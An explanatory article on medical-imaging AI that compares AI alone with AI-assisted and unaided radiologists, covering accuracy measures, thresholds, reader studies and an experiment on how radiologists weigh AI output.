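# AI reading medical images alone: comparisons with AI-assisted radiologists and the automatic reporting of normal studies

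## How radiologists and AI read images, and how reading is scored

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images, such as X-rays, to find disease. Many hospitals now give them artificial intelligence (AI) software that looks for the same signs of disease. In several studies, the software alone was more accurate than radiologists who could see its output. Some health services already let it report chest X-rays and mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them.

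### From image to decision

A doctor usually requests a chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, because a patient has a symptom such as a cough. A radiographer takes the image, and a radiologist later reads it and writes a report for the doctor. In Britain, radiographers with extra training write some of these reports. Normally only one person reads the image. If the reader reports something suspicious, the patient may then have a CT scan, which builds a cross-sectional picture from many X-rays.

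Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, put the number of chest radiographs in England at more than 7 million a year, of which family doctors request about 2.2 million. Their trial, LungIMPACT, covered 93,326 radiographs requested by family doctors, and 558 of the patients had lung cancer. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that most chest radiographs are normal and that radiology departments struggle to keep up with them.

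A screening mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts of a woman who has no symptoms. The NHS in England invites women for one every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. In 2024/25 it screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026).

Most organised programmes in Europe use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the United States, one radiologist usually does. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes the Norwegian version. Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (highly suspicious). If either gives a score of 2 or more, the case goes to a meeting where two or three radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some programmes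 instead send disagreements to a third reader, an option the European Commission's screening guidelines also describe. Both methods are called arbitration. In Norway in 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to the meeting, 3.2% led to recall and 0.63% led to a cancer diagnosis. The first reading takes a median of 25 seconds.

### What the software takes in and puts out

Developers build an imaging AI by training a neural network, a program with very many adjustable values, on past images until its outputs match the known findings. The trained network then gives each new image one or more scores. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a mammography product that gives each examination one score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning that cancer is more likely. Its maker trained it on about 6 million images.

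AI products for chest radiographs usually score several findings separately. The product in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* scores eight findings, such as fluid around the lung or a fracture, and marks a finding on the image when its score passes 50. qXR, the product in LungIMPACT, checks for 29 kinds of abnormality and returns a marked copy of the radiograph.

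Newer models draft the whole report in prose. The Stanford radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong estimated that 15–20% of these drafts contain unsupported statements, such as a comparison with an earlier image that never existed. Her estimate appears in *AI and Chest X-Rays*, the Radiological Society of North America's account of a debate at its 2025 meeting.

Radiologists routinely compare an image with earlier ones, since a spot that has not changed in three years is less worrying than a new one. The product in the Swiss study cannot make these comparisons. Neither could the chest software assessed in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) by NICE, the body that advises the English health service on new technology.

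To turn a score into a decision, someone must set a threshold, the score at which a case changes category. A screening programme might recall every woman who scores at or above the threshold and clear the rest. Manufacturers often set the threshold in advance or offer a few to choose from.

### Counting hits and misses

Any reader, human or software, makes two kinds of error: missing disease and raising an alarm over a healthy patient. The table shows both for 1,000 women at a typical British screening. England's official guidance on interval cancers, *Breast screening* (2024), gives about 9 cancers found at screening per 1,000 women and about 3 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screen is due. The 4.5% recall rate comes from *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries,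 Lip and colleagues, 2026), which studied a screening centre in Aberdeen.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| Cleared | 3 | 952 | 955 |
| Total | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader flags, here 9 of 12, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls normal, 952 of 988, or 96.4%. The positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer, 9 of 45, or 20%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared women who are free of cancer, 952 of 955, or 99.7%.

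When a disease is rare, a high negative predictive value is weak evidence that a system can safely clear patients. Only 12 of the 1,000 women have cancer, so a program that cleared all of them without analyzing any images would have a negative predictive value of 98.8% and a sensitivity of zero. The number of diseased patients among those a system clears is more informative.

All of these measures depend on the reference standard, which is whatever a study counts as the correct answer. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines it as the best available way of establishing whether a patient has the condition. In breast screening, that usually means a biopsy for women with suspicious findings and follow-up for the rest. Blum and colleagues counted interval cancers for only one year and put the sensitivity of Swiss double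 reading at 88.5%. Longer follow-up would have given more interval cancers time to appear and lowered the figure.

According to the guidance in *Breast screening*, about 80% of interval cancers in England are invisible on the earlier mammogram, even in hindsight, and another 13% show changes too subtle for most readers. Most readers would have caught the remaining 7%, which amount to roughly one woman in every 5,000 screened. A sensitivity of 75% therefore does not mean that radiologists overlook a quarter of the cancers visible on the mammogram.

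Readings of chest radiographs are harder to score because few patients go on to have a test that shows whether the reading was correct. Some researchers ask expert radiologists to read the same image again, as Woznitza and colleagues did when the AI and the original report disagreed. But the FDA warns that two tests can agree and both be wrong. And if the AI detects a real tumour that the experts overlook, the study counts the finding as a false alarm.

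Other researchers use CT scans taken around the same time. This standard is firmer, but it covers only patients whose doctors had a reason to order a CT. Researchers must also decide whether to count abnormalities too faint for any radiograph to show. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, an analysis of 940 patients, excluded such findings, including nodules smaller than 6 mm.

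### What a threshold trades away

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Blum and colleagues first applied a threshold of 23 to all 22,673 mammograms in their sample. On the 11,773 from a Siemens machine, the AI flagged 23.5% of the women and 67 of the 74 cancers. Raising the threshold to 37 cut the share of women flagged to 12.9%, about 1,250 fewer women, but the AI also missed two more cancers. Specificity rose from 76.9% to 87.6%, and sensitivity fell from 90.5% to 87.8%.

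The same software gave much lower scores on a Philips machine, with a median of 3 compared with 10 on the Siemens. At a threshold of 23, it detected only 23 of 35 cancers on the Philips machine, and at a lower threshold chosen for that machine, it still detected only 27. A published sensitivity therefore applies to a product at a given threshold on given equipment, and a hospital with other machines cannot assume it will get the same sensitivity.

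To compare systems without choosing a single threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The result is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1.0 means that every diseased case scores higher than every healthy one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Researchers can also calculate an AUC for radiologists who rate their suspicion on a scale.

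The FDA recommends the AUC as the main measure for studies in which several readers read the same cases, according to *G4 & the balanced metric family*. But the AUC averages over thresholds that no hospital would use. A system that clears normal images needs a very low threshold so that it clears almost no diseased cases, and a high AUC is only weak evidence that it performs well at that threshold.

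### Where AI enters the reading

In the simplest arrangement, the radiologist sees the AI's marks and scores while reading and makes the decision. The European Society of Breast Imaging endorses only this kind of help. Its practice recommendations, *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), treat AI as an optional aid that radiologists may overrule without giving a reason in the report.

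AI can also change the order in which staff report images. In LungIMPACT, every radiologist had the AI's marks, but on randomly chosen days the software also alerted staff to suspicious radiographs so that they could report those first. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. The alerts did not measurably speed up patients' care, so reporting was evidently not the step that held it up. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without alerts, and lung cancer diagnosis took 44 days with them and 46 without, a difference well within chance.

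A third way to use AI is to replace one of the two radiologists in double reading. The other radiologist reads as before, and disagreements with the software usually go to arbitration. The effect seems to depend on which reader the AI replaces. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulated both options on 249,402 mammograms. Replacing the first reader left accuracy about the same, while replacing the second lowered sensitivity by 1.58%. Both options sent more cases to arbitration.

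Hovda and colleagues calculated that replacing one reader with AI throughout Norway would halve the time spent on first readings, from 6.5 to 3.3 person-years. The time saved is only 4.5% of the total working time of radiologists at Norway's breast centres. If the AI also raised the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would take more time than the change saved.

A related design uses the AI score to decide how many people read each mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, one radiologist read the lower-scoring examinations and two read those with the highest score.

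In autonomous reporting, the most independent use of AI, the AI issues the result on some examinations and no radiologist reads them. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of AI in screening, most of them simulations on past mammograms. In the designs where the AI alone cleared the lowest-scoring examinations, radiologists had 20% to 70% fewer examinations to read. Some of those designs also let the AI recall the highest-scoring women without a human reading, so radiologists read only the examinations with intermediate scores.

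### AI against the radiologist, and AI against the radiologist who uses it

Accuracy studies compare up to three ways of reading images: by a radiologist without AI, by an AI-assisted radiologist (who sees the AI's output before making the final decision), and by AI alone (whose output is the final reading).

Even when AI alone beats unaided radiologists, a radiologist may still add something, because the two may miss different cancers. Suppose that, of the 12 women with cancer in the table, the AI flags 10 and an unaided radiologist flags 9, including both of the women the AI missed. If she accepted all of the AI's correct flags and added those two women, she would find all 12. If she ignored the AI, she would still find only 9, one fewer than the AI alone. The separate scores are the same in both cases, so researchers cannot tell from them whether she adds anything. They have to measure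 her performance with AI assistance and compare it with that of AI alone.

Comparing radiologists with and without AI measures how much the software helps them, but not how AI alone compares with an AI-assisted radiologist. Woznitza and colleagues cite a retrospective study of 2,568 chest radiographs in which radiologists' AUC rose from 0.71 without AI to 0.81 with it. The AI alone reached 0.96, so on those images most of its advantage over unaided radiologists was lost when a radiologist made the final decision. The researchers had enriched the set with particular findings, so the gap could be different in ordinary practice.

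Health services have had little evidence of what specialists add to AI software when making their decisions. For its assessment of chest software, NICE had six studies that compared radiology specialists with and without AI, and five that compared AI alone with unaided specialists. Measuring what specialists add would instead require comparing AI alone with AI-assisted specialists.

A fair test also has to count false alarms, and human readers may contribute most by ruling these out. In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues ran an AI on the mammograms of 10,889 women alongside the usual double reading, and withheld its output from the radiologists until they had made their decision. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the radiologists had not recalled. Radiologists reviewed all of these cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. They dismissed just over half of the remaining cases because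 earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, showed no notable change. If the AI's flags had been final, all 1,345 women would have faced further tests, although a programme relying on AI alone would probably choose a stricter threshold. The radiologists may also have dismissed some real cancers among the 1,290 women they did not recall, and the three years of follow-up that would reveal them are not yet complete.

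## Studies in which AI alone did better than radiologists using it

Few studies compare unaided radiologists, AI-assisted radiologists and AI alone on the same cases. Most that do are reader studies, in which radiologists interpret a fixed set of past cases and their answers don't affect patient care. Several recent reader studies found that AI alone was the most accurate of the three, while a few found that radiologists with AI did better than AI alone.

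### Brain tumours

During an MRI scan for a brain tumour, staff often inject a contrast agent containing the metal gadolinium. Some tumours then appear brighter, or enhance, which helps surgeons and radiotherapists plan treatment. But the agent is unsuitable for some patients, such as those with an allergy or poor kidney function. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) tested whether radiologists and a neural network could predict enhancement from images taken before the injection, and checked the predictions against images taken after it.

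The 11 radiologists worked at six London hospitals and had 5 to 20 years of experience. Each read 100 cases, half with enhancing tumour and half without, and read them again within a week with the network's prediction on screen. The network had been trained on data from 9,980 other patients.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. The radiologists scored 0.698 unaided and 0.743 with the network's help, while the network alone scored 0.824. Assistance closed about a third of the gap between the unaided radiologists and the network. With it, eight radiologists improved, one stayed the same and two did slightly worse.

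The AI-assisted radiologists found almost as many of the enhancing tumours as the network did (89.3% against 92.0%), but they raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 56.7% against 72.7%. The researchers calculated these percentages by a different method, which is probably why they do not average exactly to the balanced accuracies. The gap was narrower on the AUC, which accounts for the radiologists' confidence. Their AUC rose from 0.729 to 0.837 with assistance, and the network's was 0.908.

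Ruffle and colleagues also had the radiologists assist the network, using a formula that combined the network's output with the radiologist's answer and confidence rating. The formula could limit the radiologist's influence to cases where the network was unsure. This raised balanced accuracy to 0.841, the highest of the four scores. Specificity rose by five percentage points and sensitivity fell by one. The gain of 0.017 in balanced accuracy is small compared with the 95% confidence intervals of the two scores, each about 0.10 wide. If the gain holds up in other studies, the radiologists' answers contained information missing from the network's output, and the formula combined the two opinions better than the radiologists did.

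### The same ranking in other reader studies

The prostate study by Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025), *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, is much larger, with 61 readers from 17 countries and MRI examinations of 360 men, 122 of whom had clinically significant cancer. Each reader interpreted 60 examinations once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. Tissue samples established which men had cancer, and at least three years of follow-up confirmed which did not.

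The readers' AUC was 0.882 unaided and 0.916 with AI, and the AI alone reached 0.947. Less experienced readers gained about three times as much from the AI as experts did (0.053 against 0.018). The researchers tested the improvement from assistance for statistical significance, but not the gap between assisted readers and AI alone.

In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists and trainees in Singapore read 500 mammograms. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.93. With its help, junior trainees reached about 0.86 and senior trainees about 0.88, but neither group's improvement over its unaided score was statistically significant. The four consultants scored 0.90 without AI, and the difference between their score and the AI's was not statistically significant. The study is good evidence that the AI outperformed trainees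 but weak evidence that it outperformed specialists.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) reported a more mixed result in *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*. Intussusception is an emergency in which part of a young child's bowel slides inside the next part. Two trainees and a specialist looked for it on abdominal radiographs of 158 children, with ultrasound as the reference standard. The AI alone found about 40 of the 49 cases, while the readers with AI found 23 on average, slightly fewer than they found without it. But the AI alone also wrongly flagged about 20 of the 109 children who didn't have the condition, compared with 8 for the AI-assisted readers.

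Which of these is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a hospital uses the radiograph to decide which children need an ultrasound, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary ultrasound, whereas a missed case can end in a perforated bowel. The AI's errors would then probably be less harmful.

### Experiments in other fields

This pattern also occurs outside radiology. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews.

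Because the experiments used different scoring scales, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average, and g includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a g of −0.54 would mean that the combination was 2.7 points less accurate. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

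Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = +0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Adding a person lowered performance where the AI was the better performer (g = −0.54), but the combination outperformed both where people were better (g = +0.46).

One of the pooled experiments shows both effects. Participants worked with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems the researchers studied, a person made the final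 decision, as an AI-assisted radiologist does.

The average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular radiology product, because results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain and many participants were students or online workers. The comparison is also somewhat biased against human–AI combinations, because it measures them against the higher of the human-alone and AI-alone scores, and the higher score tends to be the one that benefited more from chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the pooled studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect.

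A later analysis makes it less likely that the problem was going away. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and summarize experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and few of the tasks resemble reading a radiograph.

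### Where radiologists with AI did better

The clearest counterexample in mammography is *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). It introduces a model called VersaMammo and tests it with six radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience. Each radiologist read 500 mammograms with and without the model, a month apart, and assigned each one a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks.

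The researchers scored the readings by macro-F1. For each category, F1 combines the share of its cases that the reader identified with the share of the reader's calls for that category that were correct. Macro-F1 averages these scores over all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. VersaMammo alone scored 52.9%. With its help, junior radiologists scored 52.5%, mid-level radiologists 56.4% and senior radiologists 55.0%. The mid-level and senior radiologists beat both the model and their own unaided scores.

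Each group had only two radiologists, so a lead of two to four points could easily come from the particular people who took part. The mid-level radiologists even overtook the senior ones when both groups had the AI. The study judged answers against categories that other radiologists had assigned, so it did not measure who was better at finding cancer.

AI-assisted readers had a larger lead over the AI alone in *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, in which five readers interpreted difficult brain MRI scans. The AI alone detected 94.1% of the strokes but raised a false alarm for half of the patients without one. With its help, the readers detected 90.6%, up from 74.6% unaided, with a specificity of 84.0%. They evidently rejected many of the AI's false alarms while accepting most of its correct detections. The AI's false-alarm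 rate is a rough estimate because the reported numbers imply that only 16 patients had no stroke.

The table compares the reader studies. For the stroke study, it gives the average of the published sensitivity and specificity.

| Study | Measure | Unaided | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruffle and colleagues, brain tumours | Balanced accuracy | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Twilt and colleagues, prostate cancer | AUC | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
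| Goh and colleagues, mammograms, junior trainees | AUC | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Goh and colleagues, mammograms, senior trainees | AUC | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Lee and colleagues, intussusception | AUC | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Huang and colleagues, mammograms, junior | Macro-F1 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Huang and colleagues, mammograms, mid-level | Macro-F1 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Huang and colleagues, mammograms, senior | Macro-F1 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
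| *Challenging ischemic stroke* | Balanced accuracy | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

Most rows fit the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found. Where the AI did much better than the unaided readers, it usually still did better than them after they saw its output. In the stroke study, the unaided readers did better than the AI, and readers using the AI did best. The mid-level readers in the VersaMammo study are an exception, because they scored seven points below the model without its help and above it with its help.

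Accuracy also depends on how the radiologist's and the AI's opinions are combined. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, four radiologists read mammograms before and after seeing an AI's interpretation. A rule that merged the radiologist's assessment with the AI's had a higher AUC than either the AI alone or the radiologists who had seen its output. This result, like that of the formula in the brain tumour study, suggests that radiologists can add useful information even when they make poor use of the AI's.

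Reviews that pool many studies show less of a difference. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 studies of tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that X-rays the breast from several angles and reconstructs it in thin slices. AI alone had an AUC of 0.89 and unaided radiologists 0.88, a difference that chance could easily explain. AI assistance did not significantly improve radiologists' results at any level of experience.

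Assistance may still help radiologists. This analysis compared averages from different sets of studies, which can easily hide a modest benefit, whereas a reader study compares the same radiologist with and without AI. Lyu and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and judged half of the eight evaluations of AI alone to be at high risk of bias.

AI alone and AI-assisted readers performed almost equally well at detecting broken bones on CT. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* reports a sensitivity of 89% for AI alone and 88% for assisted readers, with specificities of 92% and 93%, but only three studies had measured assisted readers. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* reports that on ordinary radiographs, AI alone did not consistently outperform experienced radiologists, whereas AI assistance usually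 helped readers find more fractures.

### How the design of a study can tilt the result

Reader studies usually have a much higher proportion of diseased cases than clinical practice, because a natural sample would need thousands of cases to include enough cancers. Half of the women in the Singapore study had cancer, compared with about 1% of women at a screening. Regulators also accept such sets. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* includes a product approved in Japan after a test in which 50 of 200 cases had an aneurysm.

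Enriched test sets understate how many false alarms there would be in practice for each cancer found. In the pooled tomosynthesis figures, AI alone had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 74%, compared with 83% and 86% for radiologists, and the two had almost the same AUC. At these rates, among 1,000 screened women, 12 of them with cancer, the AI would find about half a cancer more than a radiologist and raise about 257 false alarms instead of 138. The true numbers would differ because enriched sets often contain unusually difficult healthy cases. Neither the difference in sensitivity nor the difference in specificity was statistically significant.

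An enriched set therefore overstates the performance of whichever reader raises more false alarms. The AI raised more in the intussusception study, so its advantage over the assisted readers would shrink if the condition were rarer. In the brain tumour study, where the radiologists raised more, the AI's lead would grow.

The choice of cancers can also favour radiologists. Goh and colleagues included only cancers with a tissue diagnosis within three months of the mammogram, so someone had presumably already noticed most of them. Cancers that radiologists had overlooked, where an AI might help most, were unlikely to be included.

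A reference standard made by experts tends to favour readers who share the experts' habits, as in the VersaMammo study. But an AI trained on similar labels may have learned the same habits. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reviewed studies of AI for fractures on radiographs, some of which used expert agreement as the standard while others used CT. The results were inconsistent, and the radiologist did better in a study that used CT. In the brain tumour study, software drew some of the tumour outlines used as correct answers, and a neuroradiologist reviewed them. The network had trained on outlines made in a similar way, which probably helped it.

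Testing an AI on images like those it trained on also inflates its score. Three of the four hospitals in the prostate study had supplied images for developing or calibrating the AI. The brain tumour network was tested on new patients, but they came from the same collections as its training cases. In a study by Lee and colleagues, versions of the model had an average AUC of 0.928 on held-out cases from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and 0.843 at two other hospitals. That drop is more than twice the AI's lead over assisted readers in the prostate study. Assisted readers would probably lose some accuracy at a new hospital too, but less if they noticed the AI's mistakes.

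Radiologists in a reader study also often lack information they would have at work. The brain tumour readers saw three kinds of MRI image but no medical history, whereas radiologists in the Aberdeen screening study could check the AI's flags against earlier mammograms. Withholding such information puts radiologists at a disadvantage but does not affect an AI that cannot use it. In European breast screening, the AI would also have to match two radiologists, which is harder than matching a single reader.

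The order of the readings can also exaggerate the AI's benefit. In the brain tumour study, the radiologists always read the cases unaided first and saw them again within the week. Practice and memory could have helped them only in the second round, so the true benefit of the AI may be smaller than the study found. Such design choices may explain some contradictory results. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* found that an AI did not increase agreement between readers, although an earlier study of the same product had found that it did. The researchers list several possible reasons, including the earlier study's break between readings and its use of expert consensus as the reference standard.

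The assisted readers' main handicap was probably inexperience with the software. None of the Singapore readers had used AI to read mammograms before, and the prostate readers practised on six examinations. Twilt and colleagues suggest that longer training would have taught their readers what the AI's scores meant and how to use them. Practice would help only if radiologists learned from it when to follow the AI and when to overrule it. A controlled experiment with 227 radiologists examined that judgement directly.

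## Why radiologists lose the benefit: a controlled experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 radiologists and found that seeing an AI's output did not make them more accurate on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same radiograph. The second mistake was probably more damaging, because it can make a radiologist less accurate than she would be without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues first issued the study as a working paper in 2023 and revised it in August 2026.

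### How the experiment worked

The radiologists read chest radiographs of 324 patients from Stanford's hospitals. For each possible finding, they moved a slider to show how likely the patient was to have it. Unless they had ruled the finding out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings. Airspace opacity is a pale patch where fluid, pus or blood has replaced air in the lung, and a cardiomediastinal abnormality is an abnormal appearance of the heart or the area around it.

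The researchers varied whether readers saw the AI's output and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which consisted of the referring doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. Every reader saw the radiograph, so there were four conditions: the image alone, the image with AI, with history, and with both.

The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest radiographs and published in 2019. It used only the image and gave a probability for each finding. Before starting, the radiologists read about how it worked and how accurate it was, watched a video, looked at its output for 50 example patients and answered comprehension questions.

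The experiment combined three designs:

| Design | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Did radiologists read the same patient with and without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | No |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Yes, in sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Yes, first without AI and then with it |

In Design 1, each radiologist read 15 patients in each of the four conditions, in random order. Nobody saw a patient twice, so memory could not affect the results, but the design cannot show how the AI changes a reader's mind about a particular patient. Design 2 can show this, because each radiologist read every patient in all four conditions over four sessions. The data suggest that readers did not remember the AI's output from earlier sessions, since their answers moved towards the AI's when they could see its output but not when they had only seen it in a previous session. Design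 3 rules out that kind of memory, but readers look at each image twice, which might help them even without AI.

Most participants worked for teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for American hospitals. Those in Design 2 worked for VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group. Overall, the participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who originally reported the same images. The researchers offered some randomly chosen participants a chance to win $120 for accurate answers. The offer didn't significantly affect accuracy, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain the results.

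To set the reference standard, five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, each with at least ten years of experience, read all 324 cases with the clinical history. The researchers averaged the five radiologists' probabilities and counted a finding as present if the average was above 50%. By this standard, the two main findings were present about 15% of the time.

### What the AI's output and the clinical history changed

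The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. The researchers used a statistical formula to combine the AI's score with each radiologist's unaided probability. The combination had an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. A radiologist who combined the two as well as the formula did would have been more accurate than the AI alone.

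To measure the effect of each kind of information, Agarwal and colleagues calculated how far each radiologist's probability was from the panel's answer. A radiologist who gave a finding a 30% probability had an error of 0.30 if the panel judged it absent and 0.70 if the panel judged it present. With only the image, the average error was 0.226. Clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. The AI's output raised it by 0.003, a change that could easily be due to chance.

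The radiologists took the AI's output into account. When they could see it, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18%. They also spent about 4% longer on each patient than they did without the AI.

A different measure gives a similar result. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same experiment by converting each probability into a yes-or-no answer for all 15 findings the AI scored. The radiologists agreed with the panel 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% with it. Some of this small gain may come from repetition, because in Design 3 the radiologists always had the AI on their second look.

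The near-zero average combines effects in opposite directions. AI assistance reduced the radiologists' error when the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, but when the probability was in the middle of the range, their error rose and they made more wrong decisions about follow-up. Probabilities above 80% were too rare to show an effect either way. Even below 20%, where assistance helped most clearly, the AI alone was closer to the panel than the AI-assisted radiologists were. This is one reason the researchers would give most cases either to the AI or to an unaided radiologist.

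The effect also depended on how sure the radiologist was. AI assistance reduced error when she was uncertain after her own reading, and increased it when she had been confident that the finding was absent. Some of this pattern would probably appear without AI, because people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a less extreme one the second time. The breakdown by AI score does not have this problem, because the AI's score for a patient never changed.

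Extra information can't make a reader who uses evidence correctly less accurate on average, because she would give an uninformative score no weight. Since the AI's uncertain scores did harm, the radiologists must have been combining the AI's evidence with their own incorrectly. The researchers built a model to find out how.

### A model of how readers change their minds

The model uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The strength of new evidence is its likelihood ratio. If an AI gives a particular score to 40% of patients with a finding and 2% of patients without it, that score has a likelihood ratio of 20. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the two:

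odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it easy to put a separate weight on each part. Agarwal and colleagues adapted a model that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

log-odds with AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's score) + d × log-odds without AI

The left side comes from the probability a radiologist gave after seeing the AI's output, and the last term from the probability the same radiologist gave for the same patient without it. The middle term measures how strongly the AI's score supports or counts against the finding. The ratio is above 1 and raises the log-odds when the score is more common among patients with the finding than among healthy patients, and it is below 1 and lowers them when the score is less common.

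The reader gives weight b to the AI's evidence and weight d to her own. If she follows Bayes' rule, both weights equal 1. If b is smaller than d, she underweights the AI's evidence relative to her own, which the researchers call automation neglect. If b is larger than d, she overweights it, which is automation bias.

There are two ways to calculate the likelihood ratio, and they can give very different answers. The raw ratio compares all patients who have the finding with all patients who don't. It is correct if the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's. But a radiologist and an AI that look at the same pale patch will both tend to raise their estimates because of it. In that case, the correct ratio makes the same comparison only among patients whom the radiologist had already judged equally likely to have the finding. It measures what the AI's score adds to her reading.

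A radiologist who uses the raw ratio when the evidence overlaps counts the shared part twice. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect.

In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists used the raw ratio, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they made both mistakes. With a weight of 0.26, a score with a likelihood ratio of 20 changes a radiologist's odds only as much as a ratio of 2.2 should.

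### Two worked examples

Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 10% chance of airspace opacity, and the AI then gives a high score with a raw likelihood ratio of 20. The table shows the probability she would reach under the estimated weights and the probability she should reach under two assumptions about how much of the AI's evidence is new.

| | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated behaviour (b = 0.26, d = 0.88) | 20^0.26 × (1/9)^0.88 = 0.32 | 24% |
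| Correct answer if the evidence is independent | 20 × 1/9 = 2.22 | 69% |
| Correct answer if only a ratio of 4 is new | 4 × 1/9 = 0.44 | 31% |

If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, her estimate would be 45 percentage points too low. If most of it reflected things she had already noticed, her estimate would be only 7 points too low. In that case, she would be counting some evidence twice but giving all of the AI's evidence too little weight, and the two mistakes would largely cancel out.

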